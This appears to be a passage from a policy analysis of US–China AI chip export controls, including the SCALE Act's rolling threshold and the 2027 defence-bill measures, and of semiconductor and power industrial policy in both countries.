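In a letter to Lutnick on 25 August 2025, Moolenaar, the House China committee's chairman, proposed basing export limits on China's best chips instead of America's (House Select Committee on the CCP, 2025). He objected to selling China "our fourth best chip" or one with half the performance of the best American chip. Under his *rolling technical threshold*, American companies could sell China only chips that were marginally better than the best chip it makes "at a commercially relevant scale", so the limit would rise as Chinese chips improved. He also wanted to apply the threshold to rented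 compute and to hold China's total compute to 10 percent of America's.

The letter supports this by comparing 200,000 Ascends with the 14 million chips American companies deployed in 2025, a ratio of 1.4 percent. The 10 percent cap concerns all the compute China has, but this ratio, which seems to leave plenty of room for exports, counts only one year's production from one Chinese company. At the end of 2025, China already had about 9 percent as much compute as the United States, counting only legal imports and chips from Chinese designers, and 12 percent when smuggled chips are included.

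Moolenaar (2026), in *Semiconductor Controls Adjusted to Limit Exports Act*, a discussion draft dated 14 April, turned the idea into detailed rules. The Commerce Department and the Director of National Intelligence would measure Chinese AI hardware and set a new limit at least once a year:

- BIS would deny licences for any chip with more than 110 percent of the performance of the best qualifying Chinese chip.
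- A Chinese chip would qualify only if its production could meet at least 25 percent of the yearly demand for AI hardware among companies in China and the other countries of concern.
- If no chip qualified, BIS would deny every application.
- BIS would also presume denial if a sale would take those countries' total AI hardware above 5 percent of the hardware in the United States.

Moolenaar introduced the SCALE Act the following week as H.R. 8306. The House Select Committee on China's *Moolenaar Introduces SCALE Act To Create Objective Chip Export Standards* (2026) gives the same three percentages for the introduced bill.

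The threshold is a ceiling, and the draft states that it does not require the Commerce Department to approve any sale or relax any control. The limit cannot fall from one period to the next without a written finding that a specific threat to national security requires it. The rule matters because newer Chinese chips do not improve on every measure. A limit based on the 910C's TPP would have stayed in place after Huawei moved to the 950, which has a lower TPP.

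### Applying the threshold to real chips

The result depends on which Chinese chip sets the limit. The table applies the 110 percent rule to four Ascend chips. The H20 has a TPP of about 2,370 and memory bandwidth of 4 terabytes per second, while the H200 has a TPP of about 15,800 and memory bandwidth of 4.8 terabytes per second.

| Chip that sets the limit | TPP limit | Memory bandwidth limit, TB/s | H20 | H200 |
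|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 8,800 | 1.8 | Under on TPP, over on bandwidth | Over on both |
| Ascend 950DT | 8,800 | 4.4 | Under on both | Over on both |
| Ascend 910C | 13,750 | 3.5 | Under on TPP, over on bandwidth | Over on both |
| Ascend 960DT (due early 2027) | 17,600 | 10.6 | Under on both | Under on both |

If the 950PR is the benchmark, the H20 has barely a quarter of the permitted arithmetic performance but more than twice the permitted memory bandwidth. An official who looked at TPP would consider it weak and safe to sell, while one who cared about running models would see a chip that Huawei cannot match in volume. The draft does not explain how to set a single limit when its metrics give conflicting results.

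The draft is not even clear about what to measure. It calls its third metric "memory capacity bandwidth", while the committee's press release calls it "memory capacity". If the metric is capacity, the 950PR would set the limit at 141 gigabytes. The H20, with 96 gigabytes, would be well under that limit, and the H200 would be almost exactly at it. The H20 might also fall outside the draft, which applies to chips in the export categories created by the 2022 and 2023 rules. Nvidia designed the H20 to avoid those categories, so the Commerce Department might first have to add it by regulation.

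The volume test is just as sensitive, because its result depends on how demand is defined. If demand means what Chinese companies actually obtain, the 2026 total would be 1.1 to 1.3 million H100-equivalents from Chinese designers plus about 89,000 H200s. The 950PR would supply 380,000 of these, or 27 to 32 percent, and would pass. Adding 300,000 H100-equivalents of smuggled chips would reduce its share to between 22 and 26 percent. If demand instead includes the 2 million H200s that Chinese companies ordered, the share would be about 12 percent. No chip would then qualify, and BIS would have to deny every application.

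Both 950 models have the same logic dies, so the Commerce Department might count them as one product. They would then qualify more easily, and the 950DT's faster memory would presumably set the limit, which would allow the H20. The 910C is less likely to qualify because the draft excludes chips fabricated outside China, and many 910Cs contain dies from TSMC. The draft has no rule on where the memory is made, so an Ascend with smuggled Korean HBM would count as indigenous.

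This test can also work against the bill's stated goal of crowding Chinese chips out of their domestic market with American ones. If that succeeded, the best Chinese chip might no longer meet a quarter of demand, and the exports that displaced it would have to stop. If Beijing instead blocked imports, Huawei's share would rise, and a better Ascend chip might qualify and raise the limit.

The 5 percent trigger would probably matter more than any of this. It counts compute that companies from countries of concern can access remotely as well as hardware inside those countries. At the end of 2025, China alone had access to about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, or 19 percent of the American stock of about 15 million. The percentage is falling because the American stock is growing faster. If 78 percent of the 37 million H100-equivalents that American designers are expected to make in 2026 stay in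 the country, the American stock will reach about 44 million. Even if China's smuggled and rented compute did not grow, China would have about 4 million, or 9 percent of the American stock, which is still nearly twice the trigger.

In practice, the bill would begin with a presumption against every sale, however weak the chip. The 110 percent rule would matter only if officials overrode the presumption or China's share fell by almost half. The goal of keeping China's compute small can justify a strict aggregate cap, but such a cap leaves little room to sell China enough chips to keep it dependent on them.

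### The bills in the 2027 defence package

AIAIAI.FYI lists three export-control bills in the final defence bill: the AI OVERWATCH Act, the Chip Security Act and the MATCH Act. The SCALE Act is not among them.

Senator Jim Banks got the AI OVERWATCH Act into the Senate's version of the defence bill in July, according to WBIW's *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026). The act would stop Nvidia and other companies from selling Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. Senate Banking Committee chairman Tim Scott, the last lawmaker whose approval was needed, agreed on 3 December to attach all three bills, according to Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026).

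The bill again bases the limit on American chips, since it bans a generation of Nvidia chips regardless of what Huawei can make. The H200 would remain eligible for case-by-case licensing. If the bill becomes law this month, the minimum ban will end in mid-2028, a few months before the Ascend 970 is due. Epoch AI expects that chip to be Huawei's first to come close to the B200. Under a rolling threshold, a B200-class chip could be exported only after a comparable Chinese chip was in volume production.

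The Chip Security Act would require a way to check where exported chips are. If the checks worked, they would also give analysts better evidence on smuggling.

The MATCH Act covers chipmaking machines and is meant to bring allied countries' controls into line with American ones. This matters most for the Netherlands, where ASML is based. China has stockpiled foreign machines, so a ban on new ones would have little effect on its output in 2027, but it could make the high forecasts for 2030, such as Bernstein's for advanced logic, much harder to reach.

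Beijing denounced all three bills as a threat to global supply chains when Congress moved to put them in the defence package in July (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). At the time, Beijing was still keeping most of the H200s out of the country. These positions are compatible if the main thing China wants from abroad is machines to make its own chips.

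## How the comparisons have shaped industrial policy

Nvidia designs its AI chips in the United States but gets most of its logic dies from Taiwan and most of its memory from South Korea. American industrial policy is largely a response to comparisons that count chips by where they are made. ITIF (2025), a Washington think tank, puts Taiwan's share of world capacity for the most complex logic chips at 92 percent, and the American share in 2022 at zero. By contrast, China has plenty of electricity but too few good chips, and its programmes use the electricity to make up for the shortage of chips.

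### Where American AI chips are made

TSMC's first Arizona factory makes dies for Nvidia's Blackwell chips in volume, on a 4-nanometre-class process called 4NP. It sends all of them to Taiwan because all of TSMC's CoWoS packaging capacity is there, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and Intel tout homegrown American chip supply chain prowess*. No factory in the United States makes or packages high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Samsung and SK Hynix make it in South Korea, and Micron, the American supplier, makes it in Taiwan and Japan. So none of Nvidia's AI chips are made wholly in the United States. Tom's Hardware expects the first AI chips with American dies, packaging and memory packaging around 2028 or 2029.

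TSMC describes the Arizona site's scale only as "tens of thousands" of wafers a month. When it announced the first factory in 2020, it planned for 20,000 a month. That would be about 1.4 percent of TSMC's total capacity in 2025, which was more than 17 million wafers, or about 1.4 million a month, and included many older processes.

For AI chips, though, 20,000 wafers a month is a lot. A 300-millimetre wafer holds about 60 dies of Blackwell's size. At a yield of 70 percent, the middle of IFP's range, 42 of them would work, enough for 21 two-die chips. A year's output would therefore make about 5 million chips, close to the 5.9 million that Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make in 2026. This is an upper limit, because Apple and AMD also use the factory.

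One factory can supply so many AI chips because they use only a small share of the world's advanced logic production. Epoch AI finds that the four largest AI chip designers used over 90 percent of CoWoS packaging capacity and HBM in 2025, but only about 12 percent of advanced logic production. Phones and other products used most of the rest. Production in Arizona has therefore given the United States advanced logic, the input that AI companies could most easily take from other buyers, but not CoWoS packaging or HBM, nearly all of which they already use.

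The table applies increasingly strict rules to Epoch AI's production estimates for 2026. The second Nvidia figure assumes the Arizona factory makes only Blackwell dies.

| Rule | Nvidia, H100-equivalents | Huawei, H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| Designed by the company | 23 million | 880,000 |
| Logic dies also made in its home country | at most 17 million | at least 540,000 |
| Packaging also done there | 0 | at least 540,000 |
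| Memory also made there | 0 | about 500,000 |

Huawei's last figure falls to about 380,000 if no Chinese factory is yet making HBM in volume, as Downing reported in November.

Counting wafers also understates the gap between the two countries. Intel's newest Arizona factory can start more than 10,000 wafers a week on its 18A process, or about 43,000 a month. Adding 20,000 for TSMC gives about 63,000 a month, almost the same as SemiAnalysis's estimate of 60,000 for SMIC's advanced capacity in 2026. But at the yields assumed here, a wafer of Blackwell dies supplies about 5.6 times as much compute as a wafer of Ascend 950 dies. Intel's wafers mostly become ordinary processors, and Intel does not expect standard yields on 18A until early 2027.

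### If Taiwanese supply stopped

If a blockade or an earthquake cut off Taiwan's factories, Nvidia would still have dies from Arizona and memory from South Korea, but no working CoWoS line to join them. It could try other packaging companies, but they would need time to qualify a process that TSMC runs at scale only in Taiwan. Korean memory might also run short because, according to CNAS, parts of memory chips use logic wafers too. Production of Rubin, Nvidia's newest chip, would be hit harder than production of Blackwell because Rubin needs a 3-nanometre process that Arizona does not yet have.

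Huawei would lose much less of its current production, because SMIC makes the dies for its Ascend 950s and most of the TSMC dies and Korean memory for its remaining 910Cs are already in China. For a year or two, China could therefore make more new AI chips than the United States, a reversal that could not be predicted from counts by designer. China would also lose its supply of new chips from Nvidia, whose chips provided about half the compute in China at the end of 2025.

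The installed stock would change much more slowly. By the earlier estimates, the United States will have about 44 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2026, and China will have about 3 million inside its borders. China would need more than 40 years to make up the difference at Huawei's 2026 rate of production, or about three years at the rate in Epoch AI's optimistic scenario for 2030. A short interruption would leave the American lead almost intact, but one lasting several years could end it, especially as the American chips wore out.

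The economic damage would spread far beyond AI. A 2023 working paper from the US International Trade Commission, cited by ITIF, estimated that a major disruption would raise American prices for logic chips by 59 percent. That figure is an average across many products with suppliers elsewhere. Higher prices would do little at first to increase the supply of the most advanced AI chips, because no other factory could make them.

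### Grants, equity stakes and the next factories

The CHIPS Act of 2022 provided $39 billion for grants to build and expand chip factories in the United States, plus a tax credit. CSET's *Sustaining U.S. Competitiveness in Semiconductor Manufacturing* recommended spending at least $23 billion of the incentives on leading-edge logic, and expected this to meet all American demand until about 2027. The country is far from that goal. Two companies now make leading-edge wafers there, up from none, but *TSMC Overseas Fabs* (Patel, Lee and Koch, 2025) still puts more than 90 percent of TSMC's capacity in Taiwan. CSET made its forecast before the boom in AI chips.

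The next plants will fill some of the gaps:

| Plant | What it will do | Planned start of production |
|---|---|---|
| Micron, Idaho, first factory | Make ordinary memory dies | Mid-2027 |
| TSMC, Arizona, second factory | Make 3-nanometre logic | Third quarter of 2027 |
| Amkor, Arizona | Package chips for Nvidia and Apple | Early 2028 |
| SK Hynix, Indiana | Package HBM | Second half of 2028 |
| TSMC, Arizona, packaging plant | CoWoS packaging | Before 2029 |

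The date for Micron comes from I-Connect007, and the one for TSMC's second factory comes from the company's October earnings call, as transcribed in Wallstreetcn's *台积电法说会* (2026). TSMC is also building factories for 2-nanometre and newer processes, and at least one could open by early 2029, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC to build 30% of its 2nm and more advanced chips*. The same article gives a long-term target for the site of at least 100,000 wafers a month, five times the first factory's planned output, but TSMC has set no date for reaching it.

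Memory production will take the longest to bring to the United States. Micron's *U.S. expansion* page lists up to $6.4 billion in CHIPS Act grants to support two factories in Idaho and two in New York, and to modernise one in Virginia. But Micron's chief executive told investors that the company would bring advanced packaging for high-bandwidth memory (HBM) to the United States only after it made enough memory wafers there. Tom's Hardware therefore expects the first American-made Micron HBM to be HBM5 or HBM6, at least one generation after the HBM4 used in today's newest chips. SK Hynix's Indiana plant will package memory sooner, but it will not make the dies.

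In July 2026 TSMC raised its planned investment in Arizona by $100 billion, to $265 billion. Chief executive C. C. Wei said on the *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026) that this would probably mean four or more additional factories, including packaging, and that the schedule "will depend on the market situation". The investment total is therefore a poor guide to how many wafers the site will produce by a given year.

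A deadline this month may affect those plans. In July 2025, Congress raised the tax credit for chip factories to 35 percent of spending on buildings and equipment, but projects that start construction after 31 December 2026 do not qualify. Amkor and SK Hynix have already started construction, as has TSMC on its first few factories. Unless Congress extends the credit, later factories will miss it when the United States needs packaging most.

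The US government has also taken a 10 percent stake in Intel in exchange for $8.9 billion in promised CHIPS Act money, TechSpot reports. The aim was to keep at least one American company making leading-edge logic chips in case access to Taiwan ended. For AI chips, Intel's packaging may matter more than its wafers, since Intel is the only company doing advanced packaging at scale in the United States. Google has reportedly booked Intel to package more than 3 million of its AI chips in 2028. The stake adds no capacity, because the government would have paid most of the money anyway.

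### Chip tariffs

Tariffs address the same dependence by making imports more expensive. In January 2026 the administration imposed a 25 percent duty on some advanced logic chips under Section 232, a law that lets the president tax imports on national security grounds. It exempted chips for American data centres, so $143.2 billion of processing units entered the country largely untaxed in the first half of 2026, according to *Exemption that shields US$143 billion of US server imports* (Hsiao, 2026). The duty probably does more to collect the government's 25 percent share of H200 sales to China than to reduce dependence on imports, since those chips must pass through the United States for testing.

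Without the exemption, the duty on the same imports would have come to about $36 billion in six months. It would add about $10,000 to the price of a $40,000 B300, more than the $6,500 that the chip's electricity would cost over five years at $60 per megawatt-hour. A tariff meant to strengthen American chipmaking could therefore hurt American AI companies more than a doubling of their electricity price would.

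The administration has not committed to keeping or ending the exemption. A review that could have ended it was due on 1 July, but the government had not published it by late August (Stan, *What the US semiconductor tariff does and does not currently touch*, 2026). In September Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that companies producing in the United States would not pay the planned duties and that others should expect them (The Korea Times, *Lutnick*, 2026). New tariffs on countries accused of industrial overcapacity, announced in November, exclude chips because Section 232 already covers them (ETNews, 2026).

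Under Lutnick's rule, most AI chips might avoid the tariff even if they came from Asia. TSMC already produces in Arizona, and the three large HBM makers are all building or expanding in the United States. The tariff threat may have encouraged those plans, but strong demand explains them equally well. TSMC cited orders from its American customers as the reason it brought forward its second factory.

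Lutnick's broader goal of moving about 40 percent of Taiwan's chipmaking to the United States doesn't fit the companies' plans. TSMC intends to build 13 advanced factories and packaging plants in Taiwan over the next several years and five or six abroad, some outside the United States. If the plants were all the same size, about 30 percent of the new capacity would be overseas. Nearly all the existing capacity is in Taiwan.

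### American power measures

The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 responded to a different comparison, which shows China building power plants much faster. According to ARI's *The Weakest Link*, an analysis from a US advocacy group, the plan's main steps were for agencies to create quicker environmental reviews for large data centres and find federal and military land with good access to power. The Energy Department chose four of its own sites that month, including Oak Ridge in Tennessee and the Idaho National Laboratory.

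These measures address real delays in approving and siting projects, but they do not shorten the five-year wait for gas turbines or the two-to-three-year wait for transformers. A data centre on federal land also still needs a grid connection or its own power plant. To speed up connections, the Energy Department asked the federal energy regulator in October 2025 to consider national rules for large customers, with faster studies for those willing to reduce their demand when power is short. This is close to what the IEA recommends, and may do more than new sites because it uses existing generators.

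The other measures with stated capacities are small compared with what data centres need. An executive order of May 2025 set a target of 5 gigawatts of extra output from existing nuclear reactors by 2030. That would produce about 40 terawatt-hours a year, less than a tenth of the increase in data-centre demand in Berkeley Lab's central forecast. The same month, the Energy Department ordered a coal plant of about 1.4 gigawatts in Michigan to stay open past its planned closure. Keeping an old plant open helps the reserve margin as much as building an equally reliable new one, but statistics on new capacity don't count it.

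Most of the 53 gigawatts that American developers completed in 2025 did not result from these policies, because large power projects take years and companies had planned nearly all of this capacity before the Action Plan. The same is true of much of the 86 gigawatts planned for 2026. A better test of the policies will be whether projects that applied after July 2025 take less time to start operating than earlier ones did.

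There is some evidence that power is not currently holding up chip orders. Wei said in October 2026 that TSMC had sent its own teams to check construction and power supplies at American data centres, and that the results were good. TSMC has an obvious reason to reassure investors, but it also has a strong reason to check carefully, because it would be left with expensive idle factories if its customers could not use their chips.

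### China's chip funds and buying rules

China's main chip fund, the National Integrated Circuit Industry Investment Fund (the "Big Fund"), dates from 2014. It buys shares in chip companies and has funded both SMIC and CXMT. Its third round, in 2024, had 344 billion yuan in capital. SemiAnalysis estimates that SMIC's advanced capacity grew from 45,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 60,000 in 2026, and expects CXMT to reach about 350,000 memory wafers a month by the end of the year. Record memory prices also helped pay for CXMT's expansion, so these large increases are not all due to the fund.

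The fund has been less successful at directing money to the tightest shortage, Huawei's lack of HBM. Only about 9 percent of CXMT's wafers would go to HBM, because ordinary memory is more profitable. A government that judged CXMT by its total wafers would consider it a great success despite this shortage.

The Communist Party's recommendations for the 2026–2030 five-year plan, published in October 2025, call for "extraordinary measures" to achieve breakthroughs in chips and other key technologies. In November 2025, Reuters reported that China had told state-funded data centres to use only Chinese AI chips, and that sites less than 30 percent complete had to remove foreign chips or cancel orders for them. In December, Reuters reported that chipmakers seeking approval for new factories had to show that at least half their equipment was Chinese.

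Both rules sacrifice some output now for a larger domestic industry later. The data-centre rule guarantees Huawei and its Chinese rivals a market, but they were already selling everything they could make in 2026, so its immediate effect was to reduce the compute available to state-funded sites. The equipment rule gives Chinese toolmakers the demanding customers they need to improve, though factories with less precise machines will probably have lower yields at first. If controls on foreign machines tighten further, as the MATCH Act would require, the toolmakers' early experience could be worth the lower yields.

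### Cheap power for less efficient chips

Several western and northern provinces, including Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia, offer discounts on electricity to large data centres that use Chinese chips. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that the discounts cut bills by up to half and lowered the price to about 0.4 yuan per kilowatt-hour ($60 per megawatt-hour). Local governments introduced them after companies such as ByteDance and Alibaba complained that Chinese chips were expensive to run. According to the newspaper, these chips needed 30 to 50 percent more electricity than Nvidia's H20 for the same amount of text.

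If a Chinese chip uses *r* times as much electricity for the same work, a discount of 1 − 1/*r* on the electricity price makes the two electricity bills equal. The table uses the Financial Times' range for the H20 and the rack-level ratios from the earlier comparison of the Atlas 950 and Nvidia's GB300.

| Comparison | Electricity for the same work | Discount needed |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese chips and H20, generating text | 1.3 to 1.5 times | 23 to 33% |
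| Ascend 950DT and B300, memory bandwidth | 1.6 times | 38% |
| Ascend 950DT and B300, 8-bit arithmetic | 3.9 times | 74% |
| Ascend 950DT and B300, 4-bit arithmetic | 6.7 times | 85% |

A 50% discount more than offsets the disadvantage against the H20. Against the B300, it does so only when memory bandwidth is the limit, and it falls well short for work that depends on arithmetic, such as most training. The policy was well suited to the choice Chinese companies faced in 2025, when the H20 was the best chip Nvidia was allowed to sell them.

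Chips cost much more than electricity, so even free power could not make the Ascend 950DT as cheap to use as a B300. Enough 950DTs to match one B300's 4-bit arithmetic cost about $95,000 more than the B300, and the largest electricity discount would save only about $33,000 over five years.

The government can afford the discount. If every Ascend made in 2026 ran at full power and received the maximum discount, the discount would cost about $1.4 billion a year. Huawei's 2026 chips need 2.7 gigawatts, whereas Nvidia chips with the same total compute would need about 0.55. The difference is about 19 terawatt-hours a year, or only 0.2 percent of China's demand, though much of the extra electricity would come from coal. If production rose to 15 million H100-equivalents a year at today's efficiency, each year's new chips would need about 46 gigawatts, and the full discount on them would cost roughly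 $24 billion a year.

The "East Data, West Compute" programme brings data centres to this power. Since 2022 it has directed construction to eight national hubs, four of them in the poorer, more energy-rich provinces of Inner Mongolia, Gansu, Ningxia and Guizhou. Huawei's 170-megawatt site at Horinger is in the Inner Mongolian hub. The programme has succeeded in getting data centres built, but utilisation has been as low as 20 percent at some sites. Reuters counted more than 100 cancelled projects in the 18 months to July 2025, compared with 11 in 2023, and described plans for a national network to sell the unused computing power.

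### Do the programmes buy the right things?

Critics say that officials subsidise what they can easily count. In October 2025 Tom's Hardware criticised Lutnick's idea of splitting chipmaking evenly between Taiwan and the United States for focusing on where chips are made when the country lacked advanced capacity and packaging. The Arizona dies that go to Taiwan for packaging support this criticism. They count as American wafers, but the United States couldn't turn them into finished Blackwell chips on its own.

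Dollar figures can be even more misleading. Nvidia says it will produce up to $500 billion of AI infrastructure in the United States over four years, but most of this is the value of finished systems that Foxconn and Wistron will assemble in Texas from chips packaged in Taiwan. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga, 2026) similarly found that spending on AI equipment gave US demand an exceptional boost in 2025 but added much less to the country's output, because so much of the hardware was imported.

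However, the case against building logic factories first has weakened since 2025. Packaging has become easier to get, while CNAS reports that TSMC's 3-nanometre lines are running at or above full capacity and that customers have already booked all of a planned fourth Arizona factory. As long as Taiwan remains open, more logic wafers will help wherever they are packaged. The government says it subsidises them to protect the United States against losing Taiwan, but they help much less with that.

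China's idle data centres are the clearest example of waste from overbuilding. At 20 percent utilisation, each hour of useful computing costs about five times as much in buildings and chips as it would at full use. ARI sees an advantage in China's willingness to build even when short-term profits are unclear, and points to its high-speed railways. The comparison suits power lines and buildings better than chips, because power lines and buildings can be used with better chips several years later, while the original chips lose most of their value in that time. A hall full of unused Ascend 910Bs is therefore probably not a sensible investment, though an empty hall in Gansu with a good grid connection may turn out to be one.

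American chipmakers have tended to build too little capacity. Memory companies have gone bankrupt after building too much, and according to CNAS, only three large ones remain of the more than 20 that existed in the 1990s. TSMC and the main memory makers invested less in 2023 and 2024 than in 2022, even as demand for AI took off, which helped cause the shortage of 2026. Subsidies for spare capacity could be useful in such a cautious industry, and would work best if governments coordinated them. CNAS warns that governments might otherwise all subsidize capacity at the same well-known bottlenecks and neglect less visible materials.

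Defenders of the American programme reply that domestic production is worth having as insurance, even if it is inefficient. Christopher Ford argues in *An Insurance Policy for Dependence of US Supply Chains on Foreign Providers* that some domestic production would limit the damage if Taiwan became inaccessible and provide "the nucleus of scalable supplementary capacities". Morris Chang, TSMC's founder, called the American effort "a very expensive exercise in futility" because factories there could not compete with Taiwan's, but under Ford's argument they would not need to compete to be useful.

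TSMC's accounts give a rough idea of what overseas factories cost. The factories will lower its gross margin by nearly 2 percentage points in 2026, or about $3.5 billion on revenue of about $176 billion, and TSMC expects the effect to grow to 3 to 4 points. Patel, Lee and Koch cite a White House estimate that the 2021 chip shortage cost the American economy about $240 billion. Paying $3.5 billion a year would be worthwhile to avoid a 1.5 percent yearly chance of such a loss. The $3.5 billion leaves out government grants and tax credits, but losing Taiwan would cost far more than the 2021 shortage did.

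It is unclear whether TSMC's Arizona site could supply AI chips if Taiwan were cut off. Most of TSMC's suppliers of raw materials have not opened plants in Arizona, and the site still depends on Asia for supplies and engineering. TrendForce reports that the three-year postings of more than 1,000 Taiwanese engineers there are ending, with few local workers to replace them. In 2025 a failure at an outside gas supplier ruined wafers worth millions of dollars, and the factory's quarterly profit fell from $140 million to $1.4 million. Until about 2028, losing access to Taiwan would leave the United States with almost no new AI chips, however many wafers Arizona made, because the country lacks the packaging capacity to finish them.
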